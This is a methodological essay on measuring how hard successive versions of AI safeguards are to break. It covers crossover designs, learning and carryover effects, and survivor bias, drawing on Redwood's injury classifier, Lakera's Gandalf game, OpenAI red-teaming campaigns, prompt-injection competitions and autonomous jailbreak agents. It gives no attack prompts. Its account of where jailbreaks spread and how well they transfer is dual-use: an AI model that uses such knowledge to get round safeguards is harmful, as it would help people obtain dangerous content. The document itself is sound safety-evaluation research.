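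With that balance, practice on A still helps testers with B, but researchers can estimate such effects and adjust for them. The balance also restricts the size of the team. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) showed that the design needs as many orders as versions if the number of versions is even, and twice as many if it is odd. Five versions would therefore need a multiple of ten testers, but the prompt-injection campaign described earlier had seven.

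The statistician Ronald Fisher, who introduced Latin squares into modern experiments, insisted on choosing the square at random. Richardson points out that random choice conflicts with Williams's kind of balance. Of the 120 ways to rearrange the last five columns of a balanced six-by-six square, only four keep it balanced. A developer can still randomise which version gets which letter and which tester gets which row without losing the balance.

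### Why ABBA does not fully cancel learning

A developer with only one tester might try the order A, B, B, A. A comes first and fourth and B comes second and third, so both versions have an average position of 2.5. If practice cut the time per break by the same number of minutes at each stage, say from 40 to 35 to 30 to 25, both versions would average 32.5 minutes and the practice effect would cancel out.

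Learning curves usually fall most steeply at the start. If A and B are equally hard to break and the novice makes ten breaks at each stage, the power law with an exponent of 0.3 gives average times per break of 39.0, 26.6, 22.8 and 20.6 minutes. A, tested in the first and last stages, averages 29.8 minutes and B averages 24.7, so B looks 17% weaker despite being equally hard to break. The slow first stage raises A's average more than the faster last stage lowers it.

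Testing in the order A, B, B, A is better than testing A once and then B once, which would make B look 32% weaker. A second tester working in the order B, A, A, B would cancel the remaining error if both testers learned at the same rate.

### When one order teaches more

The crossover arithmetic works only if practice on A helps testers with B as much as practice on B helps them with A. If B instead forces testers to develop better attacks, those who start with B might later need only 55% as long on A as a novice would. Their ratio would then be 2/0.55, or 3.64. The other group's ratio would still be 1.36, so the geometric mean would rise to 2.22, an overestimate of 11%.

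Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the general rule. Averaging the two orders gives the true effect plus half the difference between the two carryovers, where carryover is the effect of the first condition on results in the second. In this example,

log 2 + ½ log(0.68/0.55) = log 2.22

Carryover biases the comparison between versions only if it is larger, on average, in one order than in the other, which is called asymmetric transfer. Differences in carryover from person to person don't bias the comparison if they average out equally in both orders.

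The asymmetry would have to be large for the crossover to be as misleading as the simple before-and-after comparison, which is off by a factor of 0.68. The crossover would overstate the improvement by the same proportion only if testers who had attacked B first then took about 0.31 times as long on A as novices. It would understate the improvement by that much only if they took 47% longer on A than novices.

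The direction of the asymmetry is hard to predict. The psychologist Poulton, who warned about asymmetric transfer from the 1960s onwards, suggested that people learn a strategy in one condition and then use it in another where it is unnecessary or unsuitable. Richardson reports that researchers disputed this explanation but broadly agreed that carryover complicates such experiments. A red-teamer who has learned elaborate attacks on B might waste time trying them on A, where something simple would work, and the crossover would then understate B's improvement over A.

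Discouragement could have the same effect. Vegas and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers who knew Java but not Scala used both languages. The researchers suggest that those who struggled with Scala first might have started the Java task in a bad mood and done worse on it. Testers who spend two weeks failing to break B might likewise put less effort into A.

The rule for ending a session can also create asymmetry. Suppose the novices work for 400 minutes per session instead of stopping after ten breaks, with the same power law and a version B that is twice as hard. Those who start with A make ten breaks on it and then seven on B. Those who start with B make only four breaks on it, so they learn less before switching to A, where they make 13. The ratios of breaks on A to breaks on B are 10/7 and 13/4, and their geometric mean is about 2.15 instead of the true 2. Part of the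 excess comes from counting only whole breaks. Stopping after a fixed number of breaks avoids this error, but a session against a very robust version might never end.

### Testing for carryover first

Testing for unequal carryover before deciding which sessions to use makes errors more common, as Peter Freeman showed in 1989. In this two-stage procedure, which medical statisticians had recommended for years, the analyst uses both sessions if the test finds no unequal carryover. Otherwise, the analyst discards the second session and compares testers' results from the first, which no earlier session could have affected.

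Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, uses a simulation of 1,000 clinical trials to explain the problem. Each trial had 24 patients and two treatments with identical effects and no carryover. At the 5% significance level, about 50 trials should have shown a difference by chance. The ordinary crossover analysis produced 50 false positives and the first-period analysis produced 53. The two-stage procedure, which uses the first-period analysis if a test detects carryover and the crossover analysis otherwise, produced 91. In the 99 trials where the test wrongly detected carryover, the first-period analysis also found a false difference between the treatments 48 times.

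These errors occur together because both can result from an unlucky random assignment. Suppose the fastest red-teamers all happen to start with A. Their group will be faster over the two sessions combined, so the carryover test may falsely detect unequal carryover. The analyst then keeps only the first session, in which fast testers attacked A and slow ones attacked B, and concludes that B is much more robust. Comparing each tester's own results on A and B would have avoided the problem. *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* (Senn, 2022) complains that researchers still use the method more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

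A non-significant test for carryover is also weak evidence that there is none. In a survey experiment with 453 respondents, Liu and Zhang found that the carryover difference had to be 1.71 times as large as a treatment effect to be equally detectable. In simulations based on that experiment, the two-stage procedure's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when carryover was equal, but as little as 43.3% of the time when it wasn't. Vegas and colleagues concluded from a non-significant result that their experiment had no carryover, but with only 22 students, the test could easily have missed it.

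Liu and Zhang recommend asking how unequal the carryover would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the estimate of 2.22 has a standard error of 0.2 on the natural log scale, which puts its logarithm, 0.80, about four standard errors from zero. The improvement would stop being statistically significant only if the practice factor in one order were at least 2.26 times as large as in the other. In the example, the practice factors are 0.68 and 0.55, a ratio of 1.24, so the conclusion that B is harder to break holds, although the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

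In eight political science papers that Liu and Zhang reviewed, the estimated carryover difference averaged about 35% of the treatment effect, well below the roughly 117% needed to overturn the results. That is encouraging, but carryover may be larger in red-teaming, because people learn much more from spending a week attacking an AI system than from answering a survey question.

### Partial remedies

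Medical researchers usually deal with carryover by including a washout period between treatments, long enough for the first drug to leave the body. Senn concludes in *The controversy over the AB/BA design* that adequate washout is the only defence. But washout does not work for skills. Vegas and colleagues, following an earlier paper by Kitchenham, note that people can't unlearn a technique, and that even someone who seems to have forgotten it may retain a trace. The retest studies described earlier also suggest that most of a practice gain survives a break of several weeks. Breaks should still help with tiredness.

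Training testers before the experiment is more promising. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) recommends extensive practice until performance levels off, then giving the treatments in balanced order. If testers have little left to learn, their learning can't differ much between the two orders. The veteran in the earlier example had a practice factor of 0.97. If the factor were 0.95 in the other order, the crossover would estimate a true doubling as 2.02. The developer should train testers on a third system, because training on A would teach them A's weak points. But a new kind of safeguard in B could restart their learning, and the result would apply to experienced attackers, not to novices.

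Blinding testers to which version they are attacking addresses their expectations but doesn't stop them learning. Greenwald warned that people who notice the difference between conditions may form theories about the experiment and act on them. Testers who know that B is the improved version might try harder to break it, or give up sooner. Greenwald suggested disguising the important change by varying irrelevant things as well, so a developer might change the interface's appearance between sessions regardless of the version. Testers may still recognise a version from how it refuses requests. Blinding the judges who decide what counts as a break is probably easier.

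Giving testers different harmful goals for each version prevents them from simply resubmitting an attack that worked before. But one set of goals may be harder than the other, so each set has to appear equally often with each version and in each session. With two versions and two sets of goals, this takes four groups:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, goals 1 | B, goals 2 |
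| 2 | B, goals 1 | A, goals 2 |
| 3 | A, goals 2 | B, goals 1 |
| 4 | B, goals 2 | A, goals 1 |

Vegas and colleagues gave all their students the same two programs in the same order, to stop them passing on answers between sessions. As a result, the researchers could not separate the effect of the program from that of the session. The four-group design avoids this problem, but testers could hear from other groups about attacks on goals they have not yet faced. Testers also remember general strategies when they move to new goals.

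A developer with enough testers could add two more groups, one that attacks A twice and one that attacks B twice. In the asymmetric example, testers who had practised on A would need 26.5 minutes per break when they attacked A again, while those who had practised on B would need 21.5 minutes on A. This gap would show that B taught them more, whereas a basic crossover cannot separate carryover from other reasons why a version's effect might differ between sessions. But the extra groups take a lot of testing time, and each of their members attacks only one version, so they provide no within-tester comparison of A and B.

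Researchers disagree about whether to fall back on the first session's data alone. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, list this as one remedy, because nobody can verify in advance that carryover will be equal. They also suggest comparing the estimates from the two sessions as a rough check. In the asymmetric example the estimates are 2.00 and 2.47, but with few testers a gap of that size could easily be chance. Vegas and colleagues prefer to keep all the data even when carryover is significant, since experimenters usually choose a crossover because they have few people or people who differ greatly in ability.

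For a small red team, Vegas and colleagues are probably right. If each tester's two results have a correlation of 0.7, as in Senn's simulation, a crossover with a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale would have a standard error of about 0.52 using only the first session. With random error and the 0.11 bias from the asymmetric example combined, the full crossover estimate would typically be off by about 0.23, less than half as much as the unbiased first-session estimate. Larger teams reduce random error but not bias, so using only the first session would become the better choice with about twenty times as many testers.

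Some software engineering researchers do not seem to have considered these choices. Vegas and colleagues searched leading journals and conferences from 2012 to 2014 and found that 68 of 124 experiments with human participants used crossover designs. Of the 38 papers they assessed, only two mentioned carryover, and both confused it with general learning or fatigue.

### When version 2 does not exist yet

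Developers can easily randomise the order when they already have both versions, such as two candidate safeguards for the same model, and a few red-teaming studies have done this. But in the break-fix cycle, testers can't attack version 2 first because it doesn't exist until the first round of testing is over.

The developer can't solve this by bringing back the same testers and randomising the order of versions in a second round. They have all already practised on version 1, so none can show how a newcomer would do against version 2. They also know the weak points that the developer has just tried to fix.

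A crossover is still possible if the developer can run version 1 with its original safeguards and recruit people who have attacked neither version. Half of them would start with the old version and half with the new one.

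## What happened in studies that randomised which version testers attacked?

Few red-teaming studies have randomised which version testers attack. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that giving a safety filter extra training doubled the time testers needed for each break, and practice during the test is unlikely to explain much of that increase. OpenAI found a similar difference between two settings of one model, but recorded only 20 breaks per setting. In the largest study, an online game called Gandalf, players had to beat one defence before they could attack the next, so randomising the order did not make the groups comparable.

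### Four classifiers in fourteen days

In the Redwood project, Ziegler and colleagues built the injury filter mentioned earlier, a classifier that scored each new sentence of a machine-written story for the risk that it introduced an injury. To break the filter, contractors had to write a passage that the classifier scored as safe even though someone in it was injured.

The test compared four versions. The baseline learned only from story extracts. The second version also learned from attacks contractors wrote by hand, the third added machine-made paraphrases of those attacks, and the fourth added attacks contractors wrote with a software tool. All four learned from the same number of examples.

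Each contractor received the four classifiers in a random order and moved to the next one each day. Testing lasted 14 days, so everyone spent at least three days on each classifier. Contractors didn't know which one they were attacking. The classifiers' cut-off scores differed slightly, but the researchers rescaled the display so that contractors always saw a cut-off of 5%. After other contractors had checked that each passage described an injury, the researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successful attacks on it.

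| | Baseline | Trained on all attacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 2.0 |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The ranges in the top row imply that the ratio with the tool was probably between 1.8 and 2.3. The bottom row comes from a smaller experiment, and Ziegler and colleagues do not say in what order contractors attacked the classifiers in it.

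Switching classifiers daily can remove most of the bias from practice, even before the order is randomised. Suppose a contractor's time per break on equally hard classifiers falls as d^(−0.3), where d is the day of the test. If the contractor spent three and a half days on each of four classifiers in turn, the last would look 42% weaker than the first. If the contractor instead rotated through all four, one a day, the last in the rotation would look only 8% weaker. Giving each contractor a different random order should then cancel most of the remaining difference.

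The same results show how much a new tool can distort a comparison. The tool cut the time per break on the baseline from 20 minutes to 13. With the tool, each break of the final classifier took 26 minutes, twice as long as on the baseline. If Redwood had tested the baseline before building the tool and the final classifier afterwards, the measured increase would have been only 30%, from 20 minutes to 26.

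In a footnote, Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that a full day on one classifier gave contractors "the chance to learn tricks specific to one classifier". Random order doesn't prevent this, and perhaps it shouldn't, since a real attacker would also concentrate on one system. But a classifier with weak points that are easy to learn in a day would look weaker in this test than in one where contractors switched every few minutes.

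The intervals may also be too narrow. Contractors submitted 1,584 attacks in the test, and the checkers accepted 84% of them, or about 1,330. The intervals are roughly as wide as they would be if the accepted attacks were all independent, so they probably leave out much of the variation between contractors. A different group of contractors might have produced a different ratio.

Redwood's records could also show how quickly red-teamers learn, because the contractors logged their hours for two weeks while rotating between classifiers. The average time per successful attack on each day, adjusted for which classifier was attacked, would give a learning curve. The paper reports only the results for each classifier.

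### What the contractors knew before the first day

Randomising the order can't undo what testers learned before the experiment. Redwood had already hired contractors to produce the attacks used in training. They attacked a baseline classifier by hand, and later stronger models with the tool. This work yielded more than 8,000 labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues do not say whether the same people took part in the final test, but they write of "our contractors" in both cases, so some overlap seems likely.

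Returning contractors would have had less general skill left to gain, so practice during the 14 days would have been less of a problem. Their knowledge of weak points would have been a bigger problem, because they would have arrived with tricks that worked on the baseline, and the final classifier had been trained on those same tricks. The baseline would then have looked especially weak, and the measured improvement would have been larger than with newcomers.

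Something similar could have happened during the test itself. When the researchers ran each classifier on the attacks written against the others, the later classifiers caught more of them, but attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. So a trick that a contractor learned on the final classifier was likely to help against the baseline the next day, while a trick learned on the baseline was less likely to help against the final classifier. This asymmetric transfer would also exaggerate the improvement, and randomising the order would not cancel it. Nobody has measured how large either effect was.

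The way attacks were checked probably caused an error in the opposite direction, making the improvement look smaller than it was. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, the checkers could answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a passage described an injury, although "unsure" had been an option earlier in the project. As a result, many borderline passages counted as breaks. Contractors tended to submit more ambiguous passages against the stronger classifiers, so a stricter rule would probably have removed more breaks of the final classifier than of the baseline.

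The passages that beat later versions of the classifier were also somewhat less severe, according to one researcher who rated ten passages per classifier without knowing which one each had beaten. Time per break does not measure this improvement.

Even after this doubling, contractors could break the best classifier about twice an hour. This was far from the project's goal, which Redwood Research later described as a system that never produced a description of an injury, as far as Redwood could tell.

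### A game in which only winners continue

In Gandalf, players try to get a language model to reveal a secret password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised version that the security company Lakera ran for just over five weeks in late 2024. Lakera collected about 280,000 prompts from some 15,400 players.

Players started with an undefended model (level A) and then faced one with a short instruction to protect the password (level B). They then faced three defences in random order. C1 blocked messages and replies containing certain words, C2 used a second call to the model to check for leaks, and C3 gave the model long, detailed instructions. The final level, D, combined all three. The game also assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and to one of three setups: a general chatbot, a text summariser or a chatbot that discussed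 only wizards.

The assignment of models was also flawed. Lakera gave GPT-4 to one player in ten until 23 October, then raised the share to three in eight to collect more data. Players given GPT-4 therefore tended to arrive later than those given GPT-3.5, so anything that changed during the trial could affect a comparison between the models. Analysing the two periods separately would solve this. The order of the C levels was random throughout.

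Random order was not enough to make the C levels comparable, however, because players advanced only by winning. This can distort comparisons even if nobody learns anything. In a hypothetical example, one player in five is strong and beats an easy defence 90% of the time and a hard one 40% of the time. The other players succeed 50% and 5% of the time, respectively. Everyone faces two easy defences and one hard one in random order, and leaves after a defeat.

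| Position of the defence | Success against the hard defence | Success against an easy defence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 58% |
| Second | 16% | 65% |
| Third | 21% | 81% |
| All positions together | 15% | 61% |

Success rates rise with position only because the weaker players drop out.

Combining all positions also distorts the comparison between defences. Players who have not yet faced any of the three are 4.8 times as likely to beat an easy defence as the hard one, but the ratio across all positions is only 4.1. The random order assigns each defence to each position equally often, but players who lose never reach the later positions. Most survivors got there by beating easy defences, so survivors make up almost half of the people who attack the hard defence but less than a third of those who attack an easy one.

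Comparing only the first C level that each player faced would avoid this problem. At that point everyone had beaten A and B but none of the C levels, and chance alone had decided which defence came next. The published failure rates instead combine results from every position in the order.

Even the first C level would not give a fair comparison between models. In the general setup, 38% of players failed level B with GPT-4o-mini and 20% failed it with GPT-4, so the players who continued with GPT-4o-mini may have been stronger. Pfister and colleagues therefore caution that they can assess a C level's added security only relative to level B.

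Players could also leave at any time, including to play the original version of the game. Even when Lakera showed the trial to every visitor, only about 30% of prompts went to its levels. Players recorded as failing had often lost interest, so the failure rate measures patience as well as skill.

Redwood avoided this kind of selection because its contractors changed classifiers every day whether or not they had succeeded. A developer that invites only its most successful testers back for version 2 would recreate the problem. The new version would face a stronger team and look weaker, even if no tester had improved.

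### The strongest defence with the lower failure rate

Gandalf's final level shows how misleading survivors can be. These are the results for GPT-4 in the general setup:

| Level | Players who failed | Average attacks by players who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A: no defence | 11% | 1.4 |
| B: short instruction | 20% | 4.7 |
| C1: word filter | 43% | 16.4 |
| C2: model-based check | 39% | 13.9 |
| C3: detailed instructions | 93% | 33.9 |
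| D: C1, C2 and C3 combined | 78% | 86.6 |

Level D has the detailed instructions of C3 and two more defences. Apart from random variation in the model's answers, an attack that fails against C3 should also fail against D. Yet a smaller share of players failed at D than at C3.

The likely reason is that different people attacked the two levels. Nobody could reach D without beating C3, which stopped 93% of those who tried it, so only an unusually able or persistent group attacked D. These players had also practised. Adding up the averages in the table suggests that a typical player had made about 70 attacks before reaching D, and had already beaten each of D's three parts separately. Selection and practice probably both lowered the failure rate, but these data cannot show how much each contributed.

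Two other results support this explanation. Successful players needed more than 2.5 times as many attacks at D as at C3, as one would expect if D was harder. Combining defences also clearly helped when the attacks were held fixed. Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each session on a C level, in the general and wizard setups, and tried it against all three C defences. After they removed prompts that level B already stopped, each defence caught some attacks that the other two missed. Blocking every attack that at least one of the three detected would have stopped 87%.

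Comparing D with C3 among only the players who reached D would instead exaggerate D's advantage, because some of them had presumably been lucky at C3. All of them had beaten C3, so their failure rate there was zero by definition, compared with 78% at D.

Few people may have reached level D. Pfister and colleagues do not report how many did for each model, and they left the level out of their analysis of attack types because they had too little data. Since players make whole numbers of attacks, the published average of 86.6 requires at least five successful players. With five, a 78% failure rate means that 23 people played the level. If their true chance of success had been the 7% seen at C3, five or more of the 23 would have succeeded only about 2% of the time.

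Chance is therefore unlikely to explain this gap, though the 2% figure understates that possibility because this is one of nine such comparisons. D had a lower failure rate than C3 in six of the nine combinations of model and setup. Some of those groups may have been very small. For example, with GPT-4 as a summariser, the failure rate was 99% at C3 and 75% at D, but the 75% could be three players out of four.

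A software error may also have contributed. Until 21 October, the instructions for C3 in the general setup contained a wrong password as well as the right one, which could have made the level harder to pass. Pfister and colleagues believe the effect was small. It should have been even smaller for GPT-4, which the game rarely assigned before that date.

Pfister and colleagues write that only 2.9% of the people who played D in the general setup beat it, which seems to contradict this by making D harder than C3. They appear to have divided the 0.7% of players who beat D by the 24.4% who, according to the paper, had beaten all three C levels. But only 62.4% of players beat level B, and at most 18% of those who then tried C3 succeeded with any model. So no more than about 11% of players can have beaten all three, and the 24.4% probably measures something else.

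### Five levels of computing

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reasoning model is harder to break when it is given more computing to reason before it answers. Forty red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of computing, trying to obtain erotic or extremist content or help with illegal acts or self-harm. The researchers randomised the order of the levels, concealed them from the testers, and rotated testers between batches of work.

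The team kept testing until it had found 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, so each level was tested with 80 prompts that had succeeded elsewhere.

| Level of computing | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per break | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

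Breaking the model took about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and each level had only 20 breaks. If attempts succeeded independently, the 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 1.1 to 3.8. The three middle levels are too close together to rank.

Ordinary learning should not have favoured any level, since the order was random. The campaign's description does not specify whether each tester attacked all five levels or how many attempts each person made, so it is hard to judge how well the levels were balanced. A few strong testers who happened to spend more time on level 1 could explain part of the difference.

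Counting attempts instead of minutes was sensible because a model that does more work usually takes longer to reply. Time per break would therefore have risen with the level even if attacks had succeeded equally often. The slower replies might also have let some testers guess the level, despite the blinding.

The second test used fixed prompts, so practice could not affect it. The lowest level was again the weakest, with 36% of prompts succeeding, compared with 19% at the highest level. The difference is 17 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 31.

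However, the 80 prompts differed between levels. The lowest level was tested only on prompts that had beaten higher levels, and the highest only on prompts that had beaten lower ones. If beating a higher level takes a better attack, the lowest level was tested on better attacks on average. That would exaggerate a real difference in robustness, but it would not make identical levels look different.

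### Two models at once

If testers attack both versions at the same time, there is no order to randomise. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a campaign, in which 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security tried to get help with planning violent attacks. Their interface showed replies from gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor, o3, in parallel, without revealing which was which. Testers could use what they had learned against both models at any point in the conversation.

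Testers rated gpt-5-thinking as the safer model 65.1% of the time (95% interval 63.7% to 66.5%). This preference doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded, because a model could win 65% of comparisons whether both models gave dangerous help or neither did. OpenAI attributes the result partly to how much detail the replies contained.

OpenAI calls the effect large, citing a Cohen's h of 0.61. Cohen's h measures the distance between two proportions, and by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The 0.61 comes from comparing the two models' win rates, 65.1% and 34.9%, with each other. Identical models would each win half the time, and comparing 65.1% with 50% gives an h of only 0.31.

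The interval is surprisingly narrow for 25 testers. An interval that narrow would require about 4,450 independent ratings, or nearly 180 from each person, and one person's ratings are unlikely to be independent. If testers' individual win rates had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the interval would be about four points either side of 65%. That would still support the conclusion that testers found gpt-5-thinking safer.

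Parallel testing may also favour the stronger model. Testers adapt each message to the last reply, and when they see two replies, they will probably follow up the more revealing one. They then tailor their attack to the weaker model and send the same messages to the stronger one. Giving each model its own conversation would remove this advantage, but testers would then have to attack one model first.

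## Do separate testers for each version solve the problem?

Separate testers remove the practice effect if a developer recruits one pool of people who have attacked neither version, splits it randomly into two groups, and has both groups work over the same weeks. Because red-teamers differ greatly in ability, this design may need about ten times as many of them as a crossover. Recruiting a second group months later to attack version 2 also removes the testers' own practice, but calendar drift and unknown differences between the groups can then distort the comparison.

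### One pool or two recruitments

Newcomers can't remember version 1's weak points, and they haven't learned the interface or the judging rules by attacking it. Testing them on version 2 could therefore measure α(V₂, k₁), the success rate against version 2 at the first group's starting skill level, k₁, which an ordinary before-and-after comparison doesn't measure. This works only if the newcomers also start at k₁.

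| Cause of a false difference | Same testers return | New group recruited later | One pool split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' practice on version 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Differences in ability | Small | Yes, in an unknown direction | By chance only |
| Calendar drift | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advice from earlier testers | Yes | Yes | Only if it suits one version better |

Randomly assigned groups can still differ by chance, and a confidence interval takes that into account. But it doesn't cover the differences between groups recruited separately, such as people who answered an advertisement in March and people who answered another in September. Pay alone could change who applies, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the maximum reward in Anthropic's campaigns ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

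Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned workers to models without telling them which one they were attacking. But two of the safety methods relied on data from attacks on an earlier model, so those versions did not exist when the project began in November 2021. Random assignment balances the effects of changes over time only among versions available at the same time.

### How unequal red-teamers are

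Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public competition in prompt injection against AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The top 50 participants produced about 88% of the successes, an average of about 152 each, compared with 2.5 for everyone else.

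Much of this gap seems to come from how many attempts people made. The top 50 also made about 88% of the attempts. If they were the same 50 people, their success rate per attempt was about 3%, the same as everyone else's.

Even so, a few prolific people can distort a comparison that counts breaks. If a developer had split these participants at random between two identical versions, and the top 50 were equally productive, each group would get between 19 and 31 of those 50 in about 95% of splits. With 31 in one group and 19 in the other, one version would record about 1.5 times as many breaks as the other. The attack success rate would be distorted less, because prolific testers add attempts as well as breaks.

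One person's idea can also affect the success rate. A single participant in the competition produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine of the models. If each version had its own group of testers, that person would have made whichever version they attacked look weaker.

Testers differ in ability as well as effort. Ganguli and colleagues estimated how good each worker was at getting harmful replies from the models, and found that some were particularly effective. Their main results did not change when they adjusted for these differences, for how harmful each attack was meant to be, and for the platform where they had hired each worker. They could make this adjustment because many workers had made a large number of attacks. If each tester produces only one result, a developer cannot tell whether a successful attack reflects skill or luck.

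### How many testers it takes

Suppose, for illustration, that testers' average log times per break have a standard deviation of 0.8, so a tester one standard deviation slower than the median takes 2.2 times as long per break. A given tester's log times also vary from session to session, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold change in time per break at the 5% significance level.

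With separate groups, both kinds of variation obscure the difference between versions:

testers per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8² + 0.4²) / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 77

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. In a crossover with one measurement per version, each tester's ability cancels out, so the 0.8 disappears:

testers in total = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4² / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 16

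Separate groups therefore need 154 people and the crossover needs 16. The difference in testing time is smaller, 154 sessions against 32, because everyone in the crossover works twice. Giving each person in the separate groups more time would not help much, because the developer would still need 124 people (62 per version) even if unlimited testing removed all the session-to-session variation.

The advantage of a crossover depends on the assumptions, as this table shows:

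| Assumption | Separate groups, per version | Crossover, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 77 | 16 |
| Testers more alike (0.4 instead of 0.8) | 31 | 16 |
| Only one break per session | 219 | 158 |

The last row assumes that each tester finds breaks at random, at a constant rate. The time to a single break then varies so much that the 0.4 in the original example would require about seven breaks per session. When breaks are rare, luck affects the results more than ability does, so a crossover reduces the number of testers needed by a smaller proportion.

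Few expert teams are large enough to split into separate groups. OpenAI used 40 red-teamers in its experiment on computing levels. Under the original assumptions, the smallest change that two groups of 20 would have an 80% chance of detecting is 2.2-fold. A doubling like the one Redwood found could easily go unnoticed.

A developer can reduce the risk of an unlucky split by sorting testers by experience before assigning them. For the first Constitutional Classifiers campaign, Sharma and colleagues asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters. A developer could randomly divide each category in half, so that the same number of full-time hunters test each version. But applicants chose their own category, and two full-time hunters may still differ greatly in skill.

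### What changes between one group and the next

If the second group starts months after the first, it may have better attacks and tools available even though its members have never seen the system. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides some evidence of this. It used votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people share jailbreaks, to model which published prompts people were likely to use on a given day. Different prompts dominated at different times. Novices can easily find popular prompts, so a newcomer's starting point depends on when they join.

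Jailbreaks also spread through chat groups. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked them across online communities and found that 42.9% first appeared on Discord, a chat platform. But the attacks it collected from Discord succeeded only 2.8% of the time, those from the forum site Reddit 2.1%, and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. A newcomer would gain little by copying attacks at random but could gain a lot by knowing which to choose.

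AI tools may cause larger changes. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models attack nine other models without human supervision. They reported an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests and concluded that jailbreaking had become cheap and accessible to non-experts. That rate equals 68 of 70, so it may count a request as broken if any attacker succeeded against any target. If so, a newcomer using one of these tools against one system would succeed less often. Even so, a group recruited after such tools became common could easily outperform a similar group recruited before.

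On Crucible, between February 2024 and March 2025, Mulla and colleagues found automation in only about 5% of the cases in which a player took on a puzzle, and players solved about 49% of their puzzles overall. If a later group automated half of its puzzles, and the success rates with and without automation each stayed the same, it would solve about 59% without any change in the puzzles or the players' ability. This is probably an overestimate, since stronger players may have been more likely to automate.

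Evidence from ordinary users suggests less drift. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that people's jailbreak attempts were no more complex than their normal conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Users' strategies stayed much the same over time, while the toxicity of the models' replies fell. However, simple attacks can be effective, and paid red-teamers have more reason than ordinary users to look for new attacks. A breakthrough published by academic researchers could also spread rapidly, according to the study.

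Drift and practice can become hard to separate within weeks in a competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an event in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in a month. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which, according to the paper, may have inflated the success rate against it. By then, participants had practised on other models, and successful ideas had had time to spread. Newcomers assigned only to o3 would not have had that practice, but they could still have learned those ideas.

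Drift over a few weeks may be small, though. In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that the ratio of breaks to attempts stayed roughly constant for every model. Breaks sometimes came faster, in some cases when participants discovered an attack that worked on many models.

### Advice from earlier testers

Developers can pass earlier testers' experience directly to new ones through example attacks, a list of tactics, or a briefing from someone who worked on version 1. The team then keeps its skill even if every member is new, as with Scale AI's list of tactics.

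Such advice can be useful even when the old attacks no longer work. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an automated attacker that condenses experience from many attacks into a readable document for later runs. In its experiments, this document worked better than a memory from which the attacker retrieved individual past attacks. People may benefit from general lessons too, but the experiments did not include human testers.

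Advice based on version 1 is especially likely to help against version 2 if the versions are closely related. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. The direction of transfer also matters. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus.

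Giving both groups the same playbook can therefore be unfair. If the playbook contains attacks that beat version 1, and the developer used those attacks to build version 2, it will help the group testing version 1 more. Version 2's advantage will then look larger than it would if neither group had a playbook. A developer could instead withhold the playbook from both groups, or use one based on other systems.

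Testers can also share advice during a campaign. *IH-Challenge* tried to discourage this because it would make individuals seem more capable than they were. Successful testers split each bounty, so someone who would otherwise win it alone would get only half after helping one colleague succeed. Each of the 127 testers attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task, with no type repeated, so they couldn't reuse an attack on the same type of task against another system, although they could still use their general skill.

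### When fresh testers find nothing

Newcomers may lack the skill to find what experts find. If neither group breaks its version, both versions look safe and the comparison doesn't show which is stronger.

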